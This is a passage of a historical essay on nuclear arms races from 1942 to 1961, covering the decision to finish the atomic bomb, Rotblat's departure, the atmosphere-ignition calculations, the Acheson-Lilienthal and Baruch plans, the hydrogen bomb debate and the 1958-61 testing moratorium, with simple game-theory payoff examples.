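The evidence about the Soviet Union is more mixed. The physicist Joseph Rotblat recalled Groves telling a dinner party in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Groves testified in 1954 that he had seen Russia as "our enemy" since soon after taking charge. Both accounts date from long afterwards, and the Cold War may have coloured them. Stimson's diary was written at the time, and in May 1945 he called the bomb a "master card" in dealings with the Soviet Union. This suggests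 that by the last months of the war, rivalry with the Soviets was a reason to finish the bomb, but it does not show that it was a reason to start.

Money already spent also made stopping harder. According to monthly accounts that a reader of Wellerstein copied from the official history, monthly spending peaked at $111 million in August 1944. By the end of November 1944, the project had spent about $1.23 billion, or 70% of its total through August 1945.

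The money already spent could not be recovered, so it was a poor reason to continue, but it had reduced the cost of finishing the bomb to about $530 million. In the example of a party that wants only a deterrent, cutting the cost of an unneeded bomb from 2 to 0.6 raises the confidence required to forgo the bomb from 98% to over 99%. Even cautious leaders would therefore have needed better evidence to stop in late 1944 than to refuse to start in 1942.

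The government also faced embarrassment if it had nothing to show for the money. In March 1945 James Byrnes, the head of war mobilisation, warned Roosevelt that if the project failed it would face "relentless investigation and criticism".

### Rotblat and the scientists who stayed

Rotblat, a Pole in the British team, is the only scientist generally said to have left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb. He wrote in *Rotblat Account* in 1985 that his reason for being there disappeared when he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project. He sailed for Britain that Christmas Eve.

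He also tried to explain why others stayed:

- Most often, they were curious and wanted to see whether their predictions would come true before they joined any debate about using the bomb.
- Some thought that a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives.
- Some agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.

Rotblat thought that even these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was reporting his impressions of conversations, some of them long after the war, and he had not been free to discuss his reasons for leaving with his colleagues before he left.

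In *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 1989), Rotblat says that fear of the Germans was his only reason for working on the bomb. When he saw the enormous effort it demanded of the Americans, he began to doubt that Germany could build one. In a 1998 interview, he explained that he had stayed for most of 1944 because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. Groves had given Dill much the same reason.

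Rotblat's departure may have had more than one cause. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British about French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, may have wanted to calm him by removing non-British members. Rotblat acknowledged that his account left out personal matters, and his wife was still in Poland.

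His memory for dates was also unreliable. He said in 1989 that he had reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but Groves's appointment book records a meeting with him in Washington on 25 February. These problems are a reason for caution about his explanation of other people's motives, which historians have fewer ways to check, but they do not disprove his account of his own.

A scientist who left alone risked his career and barely slowed a project with more than 100,000 workers. A group departure might have had some effect, but secrecy made one hard to organise, and Groves tried to limit what the scientists learned about Germany's failure to build a bomb.

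Szilard did organise a protest in Chicago. On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, he and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that they had feared a German atomic attack and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, but even they did not ask him to stop making it. They warned that American cities would be in constant danger of sudden destruction if rival powers were left in "uncontrolled possession" of such weapons. The petition went through Groves and never reached Truman.

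### Whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, gathered a few theorists at Berkeley to study how a bomb would behave. Edward Teller asked whether the explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in a similar runaway reaction.

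The reaction could spread only if fusion supplied energy to the air faster than the air lost it. Fast-moving electrons would cool the air by giving off radiation. Hans Bethe, another of the theorists, soon calculated that the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it, so the reaction would die out.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument that a bomb would not ignite the atmosphere in a Los Alamos report of August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate far higher than they thought likely. Even then, they calculated that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, but only at roughly 100 billion degrees, about a thousand times hotter than the inside of a fission bomb. They still called further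 work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

That report came thirteen months after the first test, so the scientists who approved the test had to rely on earlier calculations. The accounts of how they decided what risk to accept come from memory. Compton wrote in 1956 that he and Oppenheimer had agreed to stop unless they could rule the danger out. He wrote that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton and reported in 1959 that he had set the limit at three chances in a million. Bethe later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability.

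If Compton remembered correctly, he would have stopped work on the bomb regardless of what Germany did, as a state does in Roussel and colleagues' model when the harm from losing control is great enough. Few other concerns seem to have been strong enough to make people inside the programme stop it.

The physicists were right that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and for a fission bomb the safety margin was large. But the people who judged the danger were building the weapon and believed they were in a race, and secrecy kept almost everyone else from checking their work. A calculated risk of three in a million is less reassuring if one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. In 1954 scientists at Los Alamos misjudged how lithium would react in a hydrogen bomb, and it exploded with two and a half times the energy they expected.

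They judged the risk of a reactor accident in a similar way. Compton's team built the first nuclear reactor under the stands of a football stadium in Chicago. Conant learned of this only in November 1942, when Compton mentioned it casually. Hershberg writes that Conant's face reportedly turned white, but that Conant thought it was too late to stop the experiment for safety reasons. The reactor ran without an accident on 2 December. That autumn Conant also urged Compton to be honest about the prospects for plutonium, so that nobody could later say scientists had lost their judgement in "the enthusiasm of the chase".

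Speer recalled in his memoirs that Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control. But the time, money and labour a bomb required are enough on their own to explain the German decision.

### What moving first brought

The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of how many people the bombs had killed by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to 210,000. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August. Historians still disagree about how far the surrender was due to the bombs and how far to the Soviet Union, which had declared war on Japan on 8 August.

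The United States then had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years, until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The monopoly was less useful than many had expected. The Americans had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and thirteen a year later. The threat of atomic attack did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its control of Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin in 1948. It may have deterred an attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

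This supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubt that finishing first brings lasting dominance. But the value of a lead also depends on when it is gained. If Conant was right that a dozen bombs might open England to invasion, a German monopoly in 1943 could have been far more valuable than the American monopoly after the war.

The Soviet Union already had a small bomb project, and Stalin turned it into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. By then everyone knew that a bomb would work. Soviet spies had supplied detailed plans of the Nagasaki bomb. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, had come to Los Alamos with the British team. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the Nagasaki design. The historian Houghton notes that American experts had thought a Soviet bomb unlikely before 1953, but the Soviet Union had one almost four years earlier than that.

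Espionage probably explains only part of that error. The historian David Holloway has suggested that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying. Even with stolen plans, it still needed mines, reactors and factories, and Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people. The Allied programme thus drew the Soviet Union into the race and saved it some of the work of catching up.

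### A race against a rival that was not running

Haydn Belfield, a British researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the Manhattan Project was a mistaken race against Germany, which had decided not to compete. He draws on Daniel Ellsberg, who helped plan for nuclear war at RAND before he leaked the Pentagon Papers. Ellsberg saw a likeness between the bomb scientists' fear of Hitler and what he and his colleagues later believed about Soviet missiles. Both groups thought they were in a desperate race with a totalitarian power and overestimated what it was doing.

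In Belfield's view, the main effect of the scientists' campaign was to bring nuclear weapons forward, perhaps by a decade. The United States spent as much as 0.4% of its national income on the bomb in a single year, which would have been harder to justify in peacetime. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. Belfield concludes that people who believe they are in a race should first make sure that they are.

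But nobody in London or Washington could have known this in 1941. German chemists had discovered fission, one of Germany's leading institutes was working on it, and the country controlled uranium mines and was collecting heavy water. Popp and colleagues' result also gives some support to the Allies' fears. If a German project begun by mid-1940 might just have produced bombs in 1944, the Allies could not dismiss the danger without knowing whether one had begun, and they were far from 98% sure that it had not. When a reader asked whether the two sides had been in a race until 1942, Belfield accepted that they had been to some extent, though not an intense one.

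According to a 1954 note by the chemist Linus Pauling, Einstein called signing the letter to Roosevelt the one great mistake of his life, but said the danger of a German bomb was some justification.

Starting the programme was therefore reasonable for people who feared a German monopoly. It is harder to defend spending so much on it while making so little effort to learn whether Germany was also trying to build a bomb. Gathering intelligence would have cost almost nothing by comparison, yet Bush had not sought any by March 1942, and Groves waited until late 1943 to form his intelligence group.

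Earlier intelligence might still have changed little. The Americans were already discussing a Japanese target by May 1943, so proof that Germany had stopped pursuing a bomb would probably have had to reach them within a year of Speer's meeting with Heisenberg to make a difference. Later proof would have removed Rotblat's and Szilard's reason for joining the work, but the Allied governments would still have had their own reasons to finish it.

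Belfield's estimate of a ten-year delay is also speculative. Physicists in several countries already understood the principle, and the MAUD Committee had argued that no nation would want to be without the bomb even after the war. A peacetime government might have moved more slowly and spent less, but it would still have feared that another country would finish first.

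## International control and the hydrogen bomb, 1944 to 1955

Between 1944 and 1955 scientists and officials proposed two ways to hold back a nuclear arms race. One was to put atomic energy under international control before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The other was for the United States and the Soviet Union to forgo the hydrogen bomb while neither had one.

### Warnings before Hiroshima

Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and soon learned how far the Allied programme had got. He expected an arms race after the war, and thought the best chance of preventing it was to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before anyone had used one. He put this to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt in August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) summarises his memorandum for Roosevelt, in which Bohr called for a complete exchange of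 scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants and weapons.

Bohr's proposal was valuable because of its timing. In 1944 no country had a bomb to give up, and an early approach might have reassured Stalin that his allies did not mean to use the weapon against him. Stalin's spies had already told him about the project, so he knew that his allies were hiding it.

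Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. In September Roosevelt and Churchill rejected his proposal for international control and ordered inquiries into Bohr in case he passed information to the Russians. Late that month Bush and Conant gave Stimson a warning similar to Bohr's. According to *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, and thought only international agreements could provide security after that.

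In June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by the German refugee James Franck and including Szilard and Seaborg, sent the government the Franck report. It argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium supplies could preserve an American monopoly. Without an agreement, it expected a race to begin no later than the morning after the United States first showed that it had the bomb. Other countries would then need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The report recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place, because a surprise attack on Japan would make it hard for other countries to trust an American offer to ban the weapon. Stimson's scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The report's estimate was close, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after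 Hiroshima.

### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. A committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, had to work out what the United States should suggest. It turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them.

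Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, rejected the obvious solution of banning the bomb and sending inspectors to enforce the ban. They gave several reasons:

- Making fuel for power stations and making material for bombs are largely the same process, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions.
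- A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments.
- Inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a factory that used a new method.
- Few able scientists would want a job that consisted of looking for bad faith.

They also thought that a country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret work. Schelling later studied this reciprocal fear.

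They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run every dangerous operation. It would own the uranium and thorium, run the mines, separation plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run small research reactors and, later, power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants believed was useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing does not really work.

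This arrangement would make cheating easier to recognise. No country could lawfully mine uranium or separate its isotopes, so inspectors who found a national mine or plant would not have to prove what it was for.

The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its own territory, other countries could respond by seizing similar plants on theirs. Barnard and colleagues thought this was the real protection, and did not expect guards to stop a seizure.

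The payoffs from the first section show how spreading out the plants could help. Suppose a country values working control at 0, a nuclear race at −2, being the only one with bombs at 4 and being the only one without them at −20. It is then in a prisoner's dilemma. If the plants are spread out, a seizure gives only a brief lead before a race begins, which might be worth −1 to the country that moves first and −3 to the one that has to respond. The game is now a stag hunt, and cooperating is the better choice if a country is at least 50% confident that the other will cooperate. These numbers are invented, but they show how the plan addressed both motives for defection by reducing the gain from cheating and the harm to the victim.

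A drawback of the plan was that the plants would bring every host country closer to a bomb. In 1946 another country would have needed several years to build one from scratch. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, estimated that a country that seized a working plant could have a bomb in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants would therefore make a breach more obvious but shorten the response window, the time between the discovery of a breach and the point when it is too late to respond.

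### Baruch's changes and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose Baruch, a financier, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him, but soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' plan. In his speech of 14 June, printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He proposed that none of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to protect them. He also left more of the mining and refining to companies and governments, under the Authority's supervision.

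The consultants had hoped that a seizure would alert other countries in time, and left each to decide its response. Baruch wanted a fixed penalty because he thought there would be no time to debate one. Defection is less attractive when the penalty is certain, but his critics, including Acheson and the commerce secretary Henry Wallace, doubted that abolishing the veto would make it more certain. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they wished, and the only serious punishment would be war, whatever the Security Council's rules. But Baruch had made the veto so prominent that he had little room to compromise.

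The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty to ban the production and use of atomic weapons. According to a press report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, countries would destroy their existing bombs within three months and pass laws within six to punish violations. Gromyko wanted to keep the veto and said that each nation should punish violators within its own borders. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, answered by listing weapons bans that had failed, according to another press report, *Soviet’s Proposal*. He said that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, but all the major states had continued their research.

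At the end of July Gromyko denied that he wanted to leave punishment to national governments alone, and said that the Security Council could impose sanctions. But the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* records that he also told the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that it could not guarantee security. The American consultants agreed that inspection could not guarantee security, but had concluded that an international body should therefore own the plants, whereas Gromyko wanted governments to rely on cooperation.

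### Which side would be exposed first

Even if both governments had wanted the same final arrangement, they would still have had to decide who took the first risk.

| | Disarm first (Gromyko) | Inspect first (Baruch) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the United States | It destroys its bombs while a secret Soviet project may continue | It discloses some scientific information but keeps its bombs |
| Risk to the Soviet Union | It has no bombs to destroy and keeps its secrets | It reveals its uranium and laboratories while the United States is still armed |

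The American plan began with control of raw materials and ended with the surrender of bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe list an early survey of Soviet resources among Baruch's changes, but Barnard and colleagues had already said in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that control of raw materials had to come first. They reassured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs on any particular date.

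The clause reassured Washington but was bound to alarm Moscow, and *Pravda* asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch, he said, was asking it to show both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

American planners could also have used a list of Soviet mines and laboratories to choose bombing targets. Several American generals favoured preventive war while the monopoly lasted. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot published a book calling for an ultimatum that the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed. Truman never adopted such a policy, but Stalin could not be sure that he wouldn't.

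Smaller matching steps might have reduced the problem but could not have removed it, because the two sides had different things to give up. The Soviet Union could not make its sites secret again after revealing them, while the United States could destroy its bombs and still know how to make more. American officials worried about disclosure too. Acheson's committee estimated that the first information the United States released might cut as much as a year from the five a well-equipped country would need to build a bomb.

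On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved the main principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan had in effect failed, since the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had slowed its atomic weapons work during the talks. The United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll on 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, and another later that month.

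Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would not have saved the plan. Drawing partly on David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, they find that Stalin was fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945 and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet territory. A Soviet physicist who advised Gromyko's delegation expected any international authority to be American in practice. Many American officials wanted the bomb so that they could defend Western Europe with small armies, and expected to keep their monopoly for many years. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in the autumn of 1945 or two powers of equal strength.

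If they are right about Stalin, he preferred both countries having bombs to neither having them. His payoffs would then have been those of Deadlock, and no order of steps would have satisfied him. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about American motives, because historians have far fewer Soviet documents. The introduction to a collection of them, *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, notes that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. It is therefore unclear how far Stalin's refusal depended on what he expected Truman to do.

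### The committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 led several American scientists, including Teller and Lawrence, to call for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super". The bomb would use a fission explosion to ignite deuterium, releasing far more energy by fusion. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the Manhattan Project, asked its scientific advisers whether to go ahead. Eight of the nine met on 29 and 30 October, with Oppenheimer as chair. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe, but had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the prospect and yet could not conclude that the country should refuse.

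The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a concerted national effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. The weapon would probably be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and devastate hundreds of square miles. Its power had no natural limit, because designers could keep adding cheap deuterium. The committee was unsure whether it would destroy a given area more cheaply than atomic bombs did.

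All eight members opposed an all-out effort, but in the same report they called for more bomb material, atomic weapons for the battlefield and work on "boosters", fission bombs that use a little fusion to increase their power.

They disagreed about whether the commitment should depend on the Soviet Union. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex calling for an unconditional commitment. They wrote that a super bomb "might become a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. They argued that if the Russians built one anyway, American work on it would not have deterred them, and the United States could reply with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. They also hoped that American restraint would set an example. At a security hearing in 1954, reported in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, Oppenheimer agreed that the annex had opposed the whole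 programme, not just a crash effort, but said the opposition was never meant to be permanent.

Fermi and Rabi, who had argued in 1939 over how seriously to take a 10% chance of a bomb, both signed the minority annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to invite other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because nobody could be confident of a design without testing it, and other countries could probably detect the test from a distance. If a country broke the pledge, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs.

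Fermi and Rabi's proposal avoided the dispute over who should go first. Neither side had a hydrogen bomb to destroy, and neither would have had to reveal its mines or admit foreign inspectors. American aircraft had just detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust, so Fermi and Rabi had good reason to think a much larger explosion would be noticed. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) quotes Fermi's later testimony that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born".

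The pledge was weak because a test comes near the end of development. A country could design its weapon in secret for years, and its rivals would learn of the breach only when the weapon worked. The pledge was therefore safe only if atomic bombs alone could deter an attack until the rivals caught up.

It would also have needed a careful definition. Fermi and Rabi thought a super bomb useful only if it released 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an ordinary atomic bomb. A country could test a device with a much lower yield, learn a good deal about fusion and claim that it had built a booster, a type of weapon the committee supported.

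### Truman's decision and the first tests

The Atomic Energy Commission voted three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. In November the commissioners told Truman that they could not make the final decision themselves, according to their report in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. The military chiefs argued that giving up the weapon would be foolish altruism. Acheson, by then secretary of state, reportedly asked how anyone could, by setting an example, persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm.

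Truman asked Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, for advice. Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission, had grave doubts, but all three signed a recommendation to go ahead. They met Truman on 31 January 1950, for about seven minutes according to later accounts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers said yes, he said he had no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

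Truman asked whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb, but not whether it would hold back if the United States did. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned similarly in 1940, when they argued that a possible German bomb was reason enough to start work on one. In 1950, however, the United States already had a deterrent, so it had less to lose by waiting. Three days after Truman's decision, the news of Klaus Fuchs's arrest for spying made waiting even harder to defend in public.

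Truman had approved a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. In August 1950, Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) reported that the laboratory's scientists still could not say whether any such weapon was feasible. Calculations soon showed that Teller's original design would probably fail. Early in 1951 Stanislaw Ulam and Teller found a better one, in which radiation from a fission bomb compresses a separate supply of fusion fuel. Oppenheimer and most of his committee then stopped opposing the work.

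| Date | Country | Energy released (millions of tons of TNT) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10.4 | First two-stage device, far too heavy to use as a weapon |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 0.4 | Single-stage bomb, with most of its energy from fission |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15 | Two-stage device with solid fuel, practical as a weapon |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | 1.6 | First Soviet two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

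The first American hydrogen device was about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Historians who require a two-stage design, including Zaidi and Dafoe, date the Soviet hydrogen bomb to 1955, which gives the United States a lead of three years. Those who count the 1953 Soviet bomb put the lead at nine months.

In 1952 Vannevar Bush proposed that the United States postpone the first hydrogen bomb test and offer the Soviet Union an agreement to hold no tests of this kind, which each side could check from outside the other's territory. The government held the test three days before the presidential election. Bush testified in 1954 that it had ruled out the only kind of agreement with Russia he then thought feasible. After the explosion, an agreement to stop testing would have left the United States with a proven design and the Soviet Union without one, so Stalin would have had less reason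 to accept.

### Whether the United States could have waited

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York concluded that the committee had been basically right. York had been the first director of Livermore, the laboratory the government founded in 1952 to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. He argued that the United States could have held back at little risk, because it would still have had time to respond if it had started work after a Soviet test.

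The dates partly support his argument. The United States took 33 months from Truman's decision to its first test. If it had waited for the Soviet test of August 1953 and then taken as long, it would have tested its own device in May 1956, about six months after the Soviet two-stage bomb. In 1955 it had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. In November 1952 it had also tested a pure fission bomb with a yield of half a million tons of TNT, enough to destroy most of a large city. A six-month Soviet lead, with only a few hydrogen bombs, would hardly have made it safe to attack such an opponent.

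But the 33 months included a lucky discovery. If Ulam and Teller's idea had taken a year longer, the gap would have been 18 months. The United States also might not have treated the 1953 test as a breach, because the bomb was only about 25 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, well below Fermi and Rabi's range, and the Soviet Union could have called it a booster. If the United States had waited for the unmistakable test in November 1955, it would have been nearly three years behind.

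Andrei Sakharov, who contributed a central idea to the 1953 bomb and later became a leading dissident, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have taken an American pause for either a trick or a sign of weakness.

Sakharov worked on the Soviet project, but he took no part in Stalin's decisions and was writing decades later. The chronology in Holloway's book supports his account. Soviet physicists had proposed work on a hydrogen bomb in 1946, and the group that Sakharov joined began its calculations in 1948, well before Truman's announcement. Stalin died in March 1953, five months before the first Soviet thermonuclear test. His successors might have been more willing to negotiate, but by then the bomb was almost ready.

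York and Sakharov can both be right, since York was judging how much the United States would lose by waiting and Sakharov was judging whether the Soviet Union would wait too. Suppose the United States would have lost 4 units by breaking a mutual pledge, because it would have given up a safer world. If it would have lost only 1 unit by pausing alone, as York's argument suggests, it needed to be at least 20% confident that the Soviet Union would also pause. If it would have lost 16 units by falling behind, as Truman's military advisers feared, it needed to be at least 80% confident. On Sakharov's account, the chance that Stalin would pause was below even 20%.

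In that calculation the choice is final, but Truman could have offered the pledge first and decided afterwards. He would have given up little by making the offer in early 1950, because Los Alamos had no workable design and needed another year of theoretical work to find one. He would have learned something about Soviet intentions from a refusal, but less from an acceptance, since Stalin could have signed and continued in secret. Truman never made the offer, so nobody knows how Stalin would have answered.

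## The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958, and none tested again until September 1961. Each government made its own promise, with its own conditions, rather than signing a joint agreement. The pause covered only explosions, and all three countries kept designing and building weapons. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of cooperation between nuclear powers, describes the moratorium as partially successful before it failed.

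### How three governments stopped without a treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 atmospheric nuclear tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history with declassified American documents. Radioactive fallout had made testing unpopular around the world, especially after an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954. President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, but the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to continue.

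On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, but reserved the right to resume if the other powers continued. They did, and by the Soviet count the United States set off more than thirty explosions in the Pacific between late April and late July.

A pause suited the United States because it was ahead. That March, a panel led by Hans Bethe told the White House that by the end of the year American weapons should be better than Soviet ones in nearly every weight class. The Soviet Union would therefore have more to gain from resuming tests, as the laggard does in Roussel and colleagues' model.

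In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed that monitors could detect most tests. On 22 August, the day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to stop US testing for a year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He said he would extend the halt a year at a time if inspection was working and wider disarmament was making progress.

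Khrushchev called this offer meaningless. In answers reprinted in Arkadev's *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1958), he said that a year was exactly the time needed to prepare the next series of tests, so a country could stop for a year and lose nothing. He also said the Western tests had released him from his March promise, but he agreed to begin talks on 31 October. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October.

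The Soviet Union then tested again in the first days of November, after the talks had begun. On 7 November, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) declared that this freed the United States from any obligation, but that it would not resume testing "for the time being". Britain took the same position. The Soviet tests stopped, and the pause continued despite this first breach. Eisenhower had reason to be patient, since a few late tests did not threaten the American lead and he would have shared the blame for ending the pause.

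### What monitors could detect

The Geneva scientists proposed 170 monitoring posts, which would detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (equivalent to 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The underground estimate was shaky, as Christian Herter, who became secretary of state in 1959, recalled in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting* that it had rested largely on a single explosion.

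American underground tests in October 1958 seemed to show that small explosions were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than previously thought. When the United States presented these results in January 1959, the Soviet delegates refused to reopen the question. They were right to be suspicious, because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

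A country might also muffle its tests. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could make its signal up to 200 times weaker, so 100 kilotons would look like half a kiloton. Such a cavity would have been hard to build, since hiding even a ten-kiloton test required a hole of about a million cubic metres, at a cost of $2 million to $4 million. But in July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him that inspectors would have to investigate about 1,715 tremors a year to have a real chance of catching a series of tests below five kilotons.

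Herter thought inspection only had to be good enough to deter cheating. In 1960 the United States asked for about 20 inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. Khrushchev regarded inspectors as spies, and Eisenhower did see inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", so he had a reason to refuse them even if he meant to keep the pause.

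### How the promises changed

As the talks dragged on, each government restated what it had promised:

| Date | Government | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 1958 | United States | No tests for a year from the start of talks, unless the Soviet Union tests |
| 7 November 1958 | United States | No longer bound, but holding back for now |
| 30 July 1959 | Britain | No tests as long as useful talks continue |
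| 28 August 1959 | Soviet Union | No tests unless the Western powers resume |
| 29 December 1959 | United States | Free to resume, but will give notice |

The American military had prepared for the pause to end. McElroy reported in *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower* that, as defence secretary, he had ordered preparations for a small series of tests from February 1960 and a larger one by mid-1960. In late 1959 Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, publicly called for underground tests. But Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev at a summit, and his advisers thought it was a bad time to resume testing.

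As a compromise, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the halt would expire on 31 December, and that the United States would then be "free to resume" testing but would not do so without warning. It would also continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. After the expiry, the United States continued to refrain from testing but was no longer committed to doing so.

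France never joined the moratorium. In August 1959 French officials said they remained free to test in the Sahara, according to Papers Past's *French Bomb*. France exploded its first bomb there on 13 February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. None of the other powers resumed testing at once, probably because France was too far behind to threaten them. But France belonged to NATO, so the Soviet Union could complain that its opponents were still testing while it had stopped. On 15 May 1961 it warned that it would resume testing if France continued.

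A treaty seemed close in the spring of 1960. The negotiators had agreed in outline to ban all tests except small underground ones, which their countries would suspend while scientists studied how to detect them. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit meant to settle the remaining questions collapsed.

### The Soviet resumption

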